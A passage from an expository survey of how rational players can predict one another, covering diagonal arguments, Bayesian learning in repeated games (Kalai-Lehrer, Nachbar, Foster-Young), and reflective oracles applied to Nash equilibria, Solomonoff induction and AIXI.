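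Rubinstein doubts that the nonexistence of an always-rational machine gives much support to theories of bounded rationality, because he thinks ordinary limits on time, memory and observation cause more interesting difficulties. That seems right for people. For idealised players, though, the theorem shows that perfect rationality can't usefully be defined as replying correctly to every program, because in many games no program does so. A narrower definition might work, but it would still have to specify what two equally capable players do in matching pennies.

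### Limited opponents, costly thought and random answers

Canning restricts opponents to rational ones, but a theory could instead restrict them to simple ones. Fortnow and Whang show that one program can eventually play optimally against any finite automaton in any repeated game, though it may take a very long time. In the prisoner's dilemma, an automaton with n states can defect until its opponent plays a secret sequence of n − 1 moves, and for some sequences the program won't find it in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. The program is also more powerful than the automata it faces, so this result doesn't explain how equally powerful players predict each other. Limiting both players can help with that. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) gives an efficient way to find equilibria of repeated games between computationally limited players, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

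In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) charge players for computation instead of limiting it. In one example, a player has to say whether a large odd number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Under classical theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. If computation costs money, the player does better to decline once the number is long enough.

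Penalising computation can bring the old contradiction back, though. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a deterministic program lowers its player's payoff by 1 and a randomising program lowers it by 2. Against any opponent, some single action does at least as well as any mixture of actions, and it carries a smaller penalty. So neither player randomises in equilibrium, and since rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium without randomness, this game has none at all. Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria exist under certain natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no extra penalty. They don't penalise players for working out which program is best, because they assume that the players already know this from experience or theory. The players in their basic model also don't read each other's code. Their framework can explain why someone would stop calculating, but it doesn't explain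 how two players first find programs that are best responses to each other.

The remaining reply is to let the programs answer at random. The proof in matching pennies then fails at step 3. If O tosses a fair coin, E can still run O's code, but the toss it gets will match O's real toss only half the time. O's coin toss is now a best response to E. But it isn't a best response to a program that always prints "heads", so a coin alone doesn't give O a correct reply to every program.

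## Can Bayesian players learn to predict one another?

Most players never see their opponent's code, so they have to predict from experience. A player who meets the same opponent repeatedly can learn from each round. The standard model of such a player is Bayesian. The player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might be using. After every round, the player applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of strategies that made the observed move likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

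*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which Bayesian players learn to predict one another. The players repeat the same discounted game forever and see every action. Each player knows its own payoffs, though not necessarily anyone else's, and plays a best response to its beliefs. Each player's prior must also give positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the true strategies. This condition, called absolute continuity, applies both to events in single rounds and to facts about the whole infinite history, such as how often heads comes up in the long run.

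### Why the predictions become accurate

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is for each player's prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it assigns some positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. Suppose Odd always plays heads, and Even's prior assigns this strategy a probability of one in a thousand. For any n, Even's prior probability that Odd plays heads in all of the first n rounds is then at least one in a thousand. This probability is the product of Even's round-by-round forecasts of heads. Each forecast of one half or less at least halves the product, and ten halvings would take it below one in a thousand, so Even can make at most nine such forecasts in the whole infinite game. By the same arithmetic, at most 687 of Even's forecasts can give heads a probability of 99% or less.

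Absolute continuity is a little weaker than a grain of truth. Suppose Odd plays heads with probability 0.3 in the first round and always plays heads afterwards. Even knows that Odd will play heads after the first round, but spreads its belief about the first-round probability evenly over all possible values. Even gives the exact value 0.3 a probability of zero, so its belief lacks a grain of truth, but absolute continuity holds because Even hasn't ruled out anything Odd might do.

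If Odd instead tosses a coin of unknown bias in every round, the same uniform prior violates absolute continuity. The long-run frequency of heads will equal the coin's bias, and Even gave that exact number probability zero. Even's forecast for the next round still becomes accurate, so a player can learn to predict the next round without absolute continuity. The stronger condition also lets the player forecast the entire remaining future almost as well as someone who knows the opponent's strategy.

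If every player predicts accurately and plays a best response to its predictions, their strategies are nearly best responses to one another. Kalai and Lehrer conclude that play comes to resemble play in an ε-Nash equilibrium, for any ε above zero. This result covers only the actual course of play. For example, two players may cooperate forever because each expects the other to punish a defection, without ever discovering that neither would. The proof therefore constructs an equilibrium with nearly the same course of play, in which the players would do what the others expect in situations that never arise.

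### A class of strategies that works

Kalai and Lehrer gave an example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The strategy gₜ cooperates for t rounds and then defects, but if anyone defects sooner, it defects from then on. The class of strategies also contains g∞, which cooperates until someone defects.

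Suppose Even is sure that Odd uses some strategy in this class but doesn't know which. Once either player has defected, Odd will defect in every later round, so Even should too, because defecting then earns 1 per round and cooperating earns 0. Even therefore only has to choose how long to cooperate if Odd doesn't defect first, and each choice gives one of the gₜ. Discounting guarantees that a best choice exists, though it may be to cooperate for ever. So for any prior over the class, the class contains a best response.

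The prior affects only the timing. Cooperating now earns Even one point less than defecting, whatever Odd does, but if Odd is still cooperating next round, Even can gain three points by defecting then. If next round's points count for 90% as much as this round's, waiting a round to defect is worthwhile whenever Even thinks there is more than a 37% chance that Odd will cooperate in both rounds. When both players reason like this, they either cooperate for ever or both defect from some round onwards.

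Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if tit for tat is added to the class. Suppose Even assigns probability 1/5 to Odd playing tit for tat and 4/5 to Odd playing g₅. With the same discounting, Even does best to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the sixth. Odd's move in the sixth round reveals its strategy, because g₅ defects in that round and tit for tat cooperates. If Odd cooperates, Even goes back to cooperating for good. No gₜ ever returns to cooperation, and tit for tat never defects first, so Even's best response lies outside the enlarged class.

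The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a rich class of strategies that contains best responses to priors over the class itself. Without the richness requirement the problem would be trivial, since the strategies in any Nash equilibrium form such a class if each player is already certain of the other's strategy and so has nothing to learn.

The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large to learn. For any rule that forecasts Odd's next move, some strategy plays heads exactly when the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less. Against that strategy, the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round. This is the diagonal argument again, with the opponent's past moves in place of its code. A solution needs a class that is small enough to learn but still contains the players' best responses, and Leike and his co-authors used reflective oracles to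 build one.

### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

John Nachbar found that for a large family of natural strategy classes, players cannot both learn to predict every strategy in the class and have their best responses in it. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) starts with a small class for matching pennies, which contains "always heads", "always tails" and "toss a fair coin every round". If each player gives all three strategies positive probability, each can learn to predict any of them, but none of the three is a best response to those beliefs. If Odd turns out to be playing heads every time, Even should start playing heads, and none of the three strategies reacts to the opponent's play.

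One best response for Even is to play either side in the first round and then repeat Odd's first move in every later round. Odd's corresponding best response is to play either side first and the opposite of Even's first move from then on. Suppose both open with heads. From the second round on, Even plays heads and Odd plays tails, so Even loses a dollar each round. Even was certain from the start that Odd would not use this strategy. After the second round, Even has seen Odd play one head and one tail, which rules out both constant strategies, so it is certain that Odd is tossing a fair coin. No run of tails can change that belief, and against a fair coin Even has no reason to switch.

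A larger class doesn't cure this. A later paper by Nachbar, *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which he circulated in 2003 and published in 2005, gives a clearer and more general version of his theorem. For each player, take the set of strategies that the opponent considers possible. The theorem concerns these conditions:

- Learnability: whenever both players use strategies from these sets, each player's forecasts of the next move become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
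- Caution: if a set contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- Symmetry: if one player could use a certain method of choosing moves, so could the other, with the actions relabelled where necessary.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the set also contains one that doesn't, and that always picks an action to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
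- Consistency: each player's set contains a best response to that player's own beliefs.

In matching pennies, no beliefs satisfy all five. Take any strategy s for Even that doesn't randomise. By symmetry and caution, the strategies Even considers possible for Odd include one that always plays the opposite of what s would play given the moves so far. Nachbar calls this the *evil twin* of s. If Even used s and met the evil twin, it would lose every round and, by learnability, come to foresee this. It would then expect to lose about a dollar a round by continuing with s, but nothing on average by tossing a coin. So s is not a best response to Even's beliefs. Even need not meet the evil twin for this to hold, because a best response has to remain one after every history that the player thinks possible.

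Given purity, consistency fails even if the players randomise. If a random strategy is a best response, then so is any strategy that always picks one of the actions the random one might have picked. By purity, the set contains such a strategy that never randomises, but the evil twin argument has already shown that it can't be a best response. The proof needs purity because a fair coin has no evil twin. If the players consider only fair coins possible, their beliefs are learnable and consistent, but purity fails.

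The theorem holds for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, however patient the players are. If the players are impatient enough, it holds for every game in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other does. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is such an action.

Limits on complexity don't help either. Caution, symmetry and purity all hold for the strategies that remember only the last ten rounds, those that a finite automaton can play, and those that a Turing machine can play, with or without coin tosses. A best response to beliefs over one of these classes has to exploit everything the player might learn, which makes it too complicated for the class. As Nachbar points out, adding more complicated strategies only makes the best response more complicated. In 1997 he left it largely open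 whether players could avoid the problem by randomising and settling for nearly optimal strategies. The later paper shows that they can't, if a nearly optimal strategy has to stay nearly optimal as the game goes on.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem remains true, but this makes it less useful as an explanation of equilibrium. Suppose both players toss fair coins, as the equilibrium of matching pennies requires, and each gives positive probability to the other doing so. The grain-of-truth condition then holds. But if Even also gives any probability to "always heads" or "always tails", tossing a coin in every round is no longer optimal for it. The players can play optimally only if their beliefs are in equilibrium before the first round. Nachbar argues that caution alone can't guarantee successful learning, though he doesn't claim that learning must fail or even that failure is likely.

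A theory of learning would be odd if it needed players who could recognise a pattern but not the same pattern with heads and tails swapped. Caution and symmetry therefore seem to be reasonable assumptions, even if people don't really consider every trivial variant of every strategy.

### Small changes to the payoffs

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young 2001) reached a negative result without restricting the players' beliefs. In its version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner one of four treats, such as an ice cream cone or a coke, depending on how the coins fall. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. The formal model adds a small random amount to every payoff once, before play begins, and each player sees only its own payoffs.

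The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If both are certain to play a particular side, they can't both have predicted well, for the same reason that the two programs at the start failed. So if both predict well, at least one must be randomising. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from both actions. Suppose Even values a match on heads at 1.03 dollars instead of 1, with the other payoffs unchanged. Even is then indifferent only if it forecasts that its opponent will play heads with probability exactly 2/4.03, or about 49.6%.

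Even's forecast depends on its initial beliefs and the moves so far. It can't depend on Odd's payoffs, which Even doesn't see, or on Even's own, which carry no information about Odd. Each round has only finitely many possible histories, so all the forecasts Even could ever make form a list fixed before nature drew the payoffs. A draw from a continuous range has zero chance of exactly fitting a number on that list. In almost every case neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

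Players who care about the future are harder to deal with, since they might settle into some predictable pattern of threats and rewards. The proof rules this out in stages:

1. Suppose that both players learn to predict. Then there are stretches of play, as long as we like, in which both forecasts are very probably accurate throughout.
2. At the start of such a stretch, both players expect to win almost nothing. Each can secure about zero by tossing a fair coin, and since one player's gain is nearly the other's loss, accurate forecasts leave no room for both to expect more.
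3. Both must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch. If Even were almost certain to play heads, Odd would foresee it, win about a dollar and toss coins from then on, which is more than Odd expects to win.
4. A player that randomises throughout the stretch must be indifferent between playing heads all the way through and playing tails all the way through. Raising its payoffs for heads makes the first plan better. If the stretch is long enough, discounting makes later rounds too unimportant to cancel the improvement. With the other payoffs fixed, the two plans are therefore equally good for at most one level of the payoffs for heads, and a random draw hits that level with probability zero.

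The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games whose equilibria all use every action, provided the random changes to the payoffs are small enough. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. This holds however patient the players are and however they learn from the moves they see. Kalai and Lehrer's condition must therefore fail in these games for almost every draw of the payoffs, whatever the players' priors.

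The result is less damaging than it first appears because it relies on strict rationality and a high standard for prediction. A player willing to randomise between *almost* equally good actions wouldn't need them to be exactly equal. And if Odd's choice depends on a private taste for milk shakes, "heads with probability one half" may be the best forecast anyone in Even's position could make, but it counts as a bad one because Odd has already decided. Nachbar suggests that in such games it can be too much to ask players to predict what an opponent with particular payoffs will do, and that they might instead learn how an opponent's behaviour depends on its payoffs. But he also found that a version of his own impossibility theorem applies to that easier task, unless the players begin in equilibrium.

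### Ways out, and what they cost

Fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, does not require accurate prediction. Each player forecasts the opponent's next move from the frequencies of its past moves, and plays a best response to the forecast. An impatient Bayesian would play this way if she believed that her opponent was tossing a coin of unknown bias. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time in the long run, as in the equilibrium, although both are wrong to believe that the other is tossing a coin. In some games with three or more actions, the frequencies never settle, and play follows cycles that are obvious to an onlooker but not to the players, who track only frequencies.

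Foster and Young (2003) replace Bayesian updating with hypothesis testing in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*. Each player holds a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, tests it often against recent moves, and adopts a new one when it fails. Players can also adopt a hypothesis they had ruled out, which a Bayesian cannot do. They play ε-best responses to their hypotheses, so they can randomise without being exactly indifferent, and they end up close to equilibrium most of the time. However, they never settle permanently, because an unlucky run of moves can make a correct hypothesis fail its test.

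Yuichi Noguchi showed in 2015 that players can remain Bayesian and still converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if they give up exact optimization for approximate optimization and their behavior is smooth. Behavior is smooth when a small change in a player's beliefs only slightly changes the probabilities of its actions. In matching pennies, for example, a smooth player shifts gradually from tails to heads instead of jumping when its forecast passes one half.

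Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, instead questions Nachbar's learnability condition, which requires players to be able to learn any strategy they consider possible. Norman proves that convergence to equilibrium requires only that they can learn *optimal* play, and that this weaker condition is consistent in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Coordination might be different because, if both players win a dollar when the coins match, the evil twin of Even's strategy loses every round along with Even. Even can therefore reasonably doubt that an optimising opponent would ever use it. In matching pennies, the evil twin wins every round, so an optimising Odd would like to play it.

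## How do reflective oracles let players predict one another?

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to get around Nachbar's theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues had introduced these oracles a year earlier for single-round games. Players can't learn from experience in a single round, so they have to get their predictions from the oracle before anyone acts.

### The oracle's rules

The players are Turing machines with two extra instructions. One tosses a coin whose probability of heads can be any fraction, and the other puts a question to the oracle. A question consists of a program M and a fraction p, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle always replies 1 for yes or 0 for no, under three rules:

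- If the probability is greater than p, it answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

M may consult the same oracle. The oracle draws each random answer independently, even when a program repeats a question, so its probability of answering 1 to each question describes it completely. An oracle is reflective if it obeys the three rules for all programs that consult it and are certain to halt with output 0 or 1.

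With such an oracle, Even can estimate to any accuracy the probability that Odd plays heads. It asks whether the probability is greater than 1/2, then asks about 3/4 or 1/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each question halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth. If the probability exactly equals one of these fractions, the oracle may answer that question at random, but the estimate still converges on the right value with further questions.

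The *liar program* takes the role of the contrarian in the diagonal argument. It queries the oracle about whether its own output is 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, the liar program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

If r is below one half, 1 − r is above one half, so the oracle must answer 1 for certain. That makes r equal to 1, a contradiction. If r is above one half, the oracle must answer 0 for certain, which makes r equal to 0, also a contradiction. If r is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random. As Wyeth and colleagues note, every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 to this question with probability one half.

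The oracle's probability of answering 1 depends on the threshold in the liar program's query. If the threshold is 0.3 instead of one half, the same reasoning gives 1 − r = 0.3, so the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

Suppose instead that a program asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half and *copies* the answer. It outputs 1 with probability r, which the rules allow to be 0, one half or 1. Different reflective oracles can therefore give different answers about this program, and each oracle's answer is correct when the program consults that oracle.

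### Why a reflective oracle exists

The liar program makes a single query about itself, so a little algebra finds the answer. A reflective oracle must obey the rules for infinitely many programs at once, and many of them query it about one another. The 2015 paper proves that such an oracle exists for Turing machines, using a proof that resembles Nash's. Fallenstein (2014) had proved a similar result about sentences of set theory in a research forum post, *Topological truth predicates*, taking the idea of random answers from mixed strategies. Christiano replied that he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had discussed a version for Turing machines in March 2013, and that he and Taylor had worked on it that April.

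The proof looks for two infinite lists that fit together. The answer list gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the output list gives the probability that each program outputs 1. The proof starts from any pair of lists and describes which revised pairs are allowed:

1. The revised answers obey the three rules, on the assumption that the old output list is correct. If that list gives M a probability above p, the revised answer is 1 for certain. If it gives a probability below p, the revised answer is 0 for certain. If it gives exactly p, the revised answer can have any probability from 0 to 1.
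2. The revised outputs look one step ahead. If M begins with an ordinary calculation, its revised probability is the old probability for the program that carries on from there. If M begins with a coin toss or a question to the oracle, it is the average of the old probabilities for the two ways M could carry on, weighted by the coin's odds or the old answer list. If M has already halted, it is 1 or 0, whichever M output.

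A pair of lists is a fixed point if it is one of its own allowed revisions. Its answers then obey the rules, given its listed outputs, and each program's listed probability agrees with the probabilities listed for one step later. If a program is certain to halt, following it for more and more steps shows that its listed probability is its real one.

Looking only one step ahead avoids a problem with programs that may run forever. Suppose a program repeats a question until the oracle answers 1, and then outputs 1. If the oracle has any positive probability of answering 1, the program is certain to finish. If that probability is zero, the program runs forever. The program's chance of outputting 1 therefore jumps from 0 to 1, and fixed-point theorems usually fail for functions that jump. The one-step averages change smoothly, so they don't have this problem.

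Kakutani's theorem, which Nash used, applies to finite lists of numbers. Here the lists are infinite, so the proof uses a generalisation that Ky Fan published in 1952. It guarantees a fixed point under these conditions:

- **The set of all pairs of lists is convex and compact.** A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Every entry here is a number from 0 to 1, so averaging two pairs gives another pair of the same kind. Compactness means, roughly, that any endless sequence of pairs has a subsequence in which every entry settles down to a limit.
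- **Each pair has at least one allowed revision, and its allowed revisions form a convex set.** Each condition either fixes an entry or leaves it free to take any value from 0 to 1, so some revision always meets all the conditions, and the average of two allowed revisions meets them too. If the oracle had to give a definite yes or no when the probability is exactly p, both 0 and 1 could be allowed but their average could not, and the set would no longer be convex.
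- **The map has a closed graph.** If a sequence of pairs approaches a limit, and a sequence of their allowed revisions also approaches a limit, the limiting revision must be allowed for the limiting pair. Suppose the limiting pair gives M a probability above p. From some point on, the pairs in the sequence do too, so their revised answers are all 1, and the limiting answer is 1 as required. If the limiting pair gives M exactly p, every answer is allowed.

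The proof also covers programs that might never halt. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for any p below 0.3 and 0 for any p above 0.5. For p from 0.3 to 0.5, the oracle from the proof behaves as if M always halted and output 1 with some particular probability in that range.

### Choosing an action with one question

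An agent can also use the oracle to decide what to do. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and its payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Its model of the world is a program that takes the agent's action as input and returns a payoff. This program may include other agents, and it may represent the agent's uncertainty about which world is real.

The agent writes a program E, which runs the world program once with action 1 to get a payoff u₁ and once with action 0 to get u₀. E then outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. Averaged over runs of the world program, E's probability of outputting 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If the two actions are equally good, either answer leads to an optimal action.

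In an example from the paper, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If we count $20 as 1 and $15 as 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle answers 0, and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more actions can compare two of them, then compare the winner with the next, and so on.

The agent gives E's code to the oracle instead of running E, gets an answer and stops. Other agents' programs can therefore include this agent without starting an endless chain of simulations.

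E varies the agent's own action and keeps the rest of the world program fixed, including the other agents' code. Comparing actions by what they cause is called causal decision theory. It leads these agents to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even against an exact copy of themselves, because changing one agent's action in the model doesn't change the other's. Fallenstein confirmed this in reply to a commenter, but added that it wasn't meant as a desirable feature.

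### Matching pennies with an oracle

Let heads be action 1 and tails action 0, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Even plays heads with probability s₁, and Odd with probability s₂.

Even expects a payoff of s₂ from heads and 1 − s₂ from tails, so Even's program E outputs 1 with probability (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2, which simplifies to s₂. Odd wins when the coins differ, so Odd expects 1 − s₁ from heads and s₁ from tails. Odd's program therefore outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁. Each player asks the oracle whether that player's program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half.

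1. If s₂ is above one half, the oracle tells Even to play heads for certain, so s₁ = 1. Odd's program then outputs 1 with probability 0, so the oracle tells Odd to play tails and s₂ = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If s₂ is below one half, Even plays tails for certain, so s₁ = 0. Odd's program then outputs 1 with probability 1, so Odd plays heads and s₂ = 1, another contradiction.
3. So s₂ is one half. The oracle must then be answering Odd's question at random, which it may do only if 1 − s₁ is also one half. So s₁ is one half too.

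Even plays the move it expects from Odd, and Odd plays the opposite of the move it expects from Even, so together they form a liar program split between two players. All the randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

The same thing happens in the chase to Dover. The oracle gives Moriarty no reason to prefer his equilibrium probability. But if both men follow its answers, those answers can satisfy the oracle's rules only if Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4.

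### From oracles to equilibria and back

Matching pennies illustrates a general theorem. When agents of this kind play a game, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to the agents' questions follow its rules. For each player, following the rules means that the answer is the better action whenever one is better, and a strategy that always picks the better action in such cases is a best response.

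Every reflective oracle therefore gives rise to a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. We can build this oracle by fixing its answers to the agents' own questions at the equilibrium probabilities. A stronger form of the existence theorem guarantees that the remaining answers can be chosen to obey the rules. The fixed answers obey them too, because they form an equilibrium.

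As Fallenstein pointed out in 2014, many reflective oracles can produce the same Nash equilibrium, because an oracle also answers questions about programs that have nothing to do with the game. Taylor (2015) therefore overstates the correspondence between oracles and equilibria by calling it one-to-one in *Forum Digest*, a short guide to this research.

Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to turn questions into a game. They start with a finite set of n questions about programs that ask the oracle only questions from this set, and at most B of them in any run. The game has a main player for each question, whose probability of playing 1 will be the oracle's probability of answering 1. The main player for the question (M, p) earns p if it plays 0. Its average payoff for playing 1 is the probability that M outputs 1, so it prefers 1 exactly when that probability is greater than p.

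M may ask the same question more than once and receive different random answers, but a main player acts only once. The game therefore needs B copy players for each question, who act independently of the main player but with the same probabilities. Let q be the main player's probability of playing 1, and c a copy's. Each copy has an auxiliary player to keep c equal to q. The copy earns 1 if it matches the auxiliary player's action. The auxiliary player earns 1 if it plays 0 while the copy plays 1 and the main player plays 0, or if it plays 1 while the copy plays 0 and the main player plays 1. Each earns 0 otherwise.

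The auxiliary player therefore expects c(1 − q) from playing 0 and (1 − c)q from playing 1, a difference of c − q. If c were greater than q, both the auxiliary player and the copy would play 0, making c equal to 0, which can't be greater than q. If c were less than q, both would play 1, making c equal to 1, which can't be less than q. So c and q must be equal in equilibrium.

The whole game has n(2B + 1) players, and each of its Nash equilibria gives a set of answers that obeys the rules. For the liar program, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. The main player earns one half by playing 0 and an average of 1 − q by playing 1, and the only equilibrium has q equal to one half. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can be used to find the answers, whereas the general existence proof doesn't provide a way to find them.

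### Does the oracle explain equilibrium?

Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for classical game theory because it removes the special treatment of players. An agent needs no list of players, because its model treats an opponent the same way it treats the weather. Unlike Binmore's machines, machines with a reflective oracle can also predict their opponents perfectly while playing, if perfect prediction means knowing the right probabilities.

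The result explains much less about why players reach an equilibrium, because the agents' design ensures that they respond optimally to their beliefs and the oracle's definition ensures that those beliefs are correct. Equilibrium then follows in a few lines. The hard part of the paper is proving that correct answers about all these programs can exist together, which it does using a generalisation of the theorem that Nash used to prove that equilibria exist.

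When a game has several equilibria, the choice among them "gets outsourced to the oracle", in Fallenstein's words. Suppose both players win a dollar if the coins match. Even's program then outputs 1 with probability s₂ and Odd's with probability s₁, and three outcomes are consistent with the oracle's rules: both play heads, both play tails, or both choose at random with probability one half. If the oracle's answers favour heads, both players choose heads, but nothing in the game or their reasoning favours heads over tails.

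The players must also share one oracle. If Even consults an oracle that favours heads and Odd consults one that favours tails, the coins never match. Each oracle would correctly predict two players who both consulted it, but it is wrong about a player who consults the other oracle. Wyeth and colleagues, whose own results depend on a shared oracle, call this assumption critical but find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They also see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player whose strategy is private to play any equilibrium strategy. For example, a player who has often seen an opponent choose rock might sensibly choose paper.

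Stricter definitions of equilibrium don't necessarily leave fewer equilibria. A workshop write-up, *mirix stanford report*, adapts trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which must be the limit of equilibria in games where each player has a tiny chance of acting at random. The corresponding oracle is a limit of oracles whose answers contain a little noise. This rules out some fragile equilibria, but all three remain in the game of matching coins, since heads is still the best response to heads when there is a tiny chance of a slip.

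The forum post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* observes that in most accounts of how agents reach an equilibrium, they learn by repeating the game, in reality or in imagination. A reflective oracle instead gives players correct answers from the start. The construction shows that players can consistently be both perfectly informed and perfectly rational, but it assumes the shared, correct expectations that a theory of equilibrium would need to explain.

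### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

Reflective oracles also let a predictor consider worlds that contain equally powerful predictors. The standard ideal predictor is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts an endless sequence of bits by treating every program that could print such a sequence as a hypothesis. Each extra bit of code halves a program's prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities as the bits arrive. *AIXI*, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, combines this kind of learning with planning. At each step it takes the action that maximizes its expected future reward, then receives an observation and a reward.

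No program can carry out either method exactly. Solomonoff induction would require knowing which hypotheses will get stuck in a loop before printing their next bit. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI isn't even limit-computable, meaning that no program's guesses are sure to converge to AIXI's choices. But the hypotheses in both methods are all ordinary programs, so AIXI's hypotheses don't include a world that contains another AIXI.

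In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) let hypotheses query a reflective oracle. A hypothesis M takes the bits so far and outputs the next one. Since M may run forever, they replace it with a program N that halts with probability 1. N queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then tosses a fair coin. On heads, N outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. On tails, it repeats the process with a threshold of 3/4 after a yes or 1/4 after a no, and so on. The successive answers are the binary digits of the probability that the oracle assigns to M outputting 1, so N outputs 1 with exactly that probability.

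The reflective predictor then picks one of these programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and calculates the probability that program gives to the bits seen so far. With that probability, it keeps the program and outputs the program's next bit. Otherwise it starts again. This has the same effect as Bayes' rule. The procedure is itself a program with access to the oracle, so the predictor is among its own hypotheses.

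The reflective predictor converges to the correct probabilities in any world that a program with the oracle can compute. One such world always produces the bit that the predictor considers less likely. An ordinary predictor would be wrong about that world every time, but the reflective predictor converges to a probability of one half for each bit, which is correct.

Reflective AIXI applies the same change to an agent. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in one of them, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium. AIXI still has other problems as a model of an agent that is part of its world, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state and prove these formally in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that real machines have no reflective oracle to consult. They expect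 real systems to need uncertainty about mathematical facts when they predict one another, which this model leaves out.

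## Do reflective oracles solve the grain-of-truth problem?

Nachbar had pointed out that adding more complicated strategies to a class only makes the best response more complicated. In 2016, Leike and colleagues avoided this escalation by giving the player and everything it might encounter the same reflective oracle.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Their class consists of environments. A player's environment is the rules of the game together with the other players' strategies. Each environment is a program that can toss coins and consult the oracle. It reads the history and outputs what the player sees and earns next. The class has one environment for every such program, so it includes every game and opponent that an ordinary computer could simulate.

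Some of these programs run forever on some histories, and no program can filter them all out. The oracle makes filtering unnecessary by reassigning to the outputs 0 and 1 whatever probability a program loses by never halting. The binary search that estimates an opponent's probabilities also finds these completed probabilities, without running the program. Every program therefore defines a complete environment, and a computer can enumerate them all.

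The player's prior gives each program on the list a positive weight. The resulting forecast is itself in the class, as in the reflective version of Solomonoff induction.

A program with access to the oracle can also compute the best response to the forecast. Because later rewards count for less, the program can estimate the value of each action to any accuracy by looking far enough ahead. But if two actions have equal value, comparing estimates would go on forever, so the program queries the oracle about which action is better, as players do in single-round games. An environment that contains this Bayesian player is therefore on the list too, and two such players can each give positive probability to a world that contains the other.

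A best response that never randomises also always exists. But Leike and colleagues note that a program with the oracle typically can't play it, and this matters for Nachbar's theorem.

### What Kalai and Lehrer's own problem still needed

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and are uncertain only about each other's strategies. In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem applied immediately to Bayesian players with the reflective class, as long as they knew the game and knew that the others were Bayesian too. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later judged that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to this problem. The 2016 paper had concentrated on unknown games, and it neither proved that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold nor constructed the class of strategies the proof needs. It also wrongly stated that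 the players must know their opponents are Bayesian.

The later paper's class contains every strategy that a program with the oracle can play. Each player forecasts each opponent's moves with a single mixture strategy, ζ (zeta), which belongs to the class and *dominates* it. This means that for every strategy π in the class there is a positive number c such that ζ assigns every sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π assigns it. Domination serves as a grain of truth because it limits how often a player who forecasts with ζ can be badly wrong about an opponent who uses π.

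If the weights on the strategies add up to 1, ζ can simply be their weighted average. Weights like Solomonoff's are harder to handle. A computer can only approach them from below, and they add up to less than 1, so the average isn't quite a strategy. Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a program Q that refers to itself:

1. Q obtains its own code by the template trick.
2. It uses the oracle to estimate how probable Q itself, once completed, would have made the moves so far. Call this number ζ(past).
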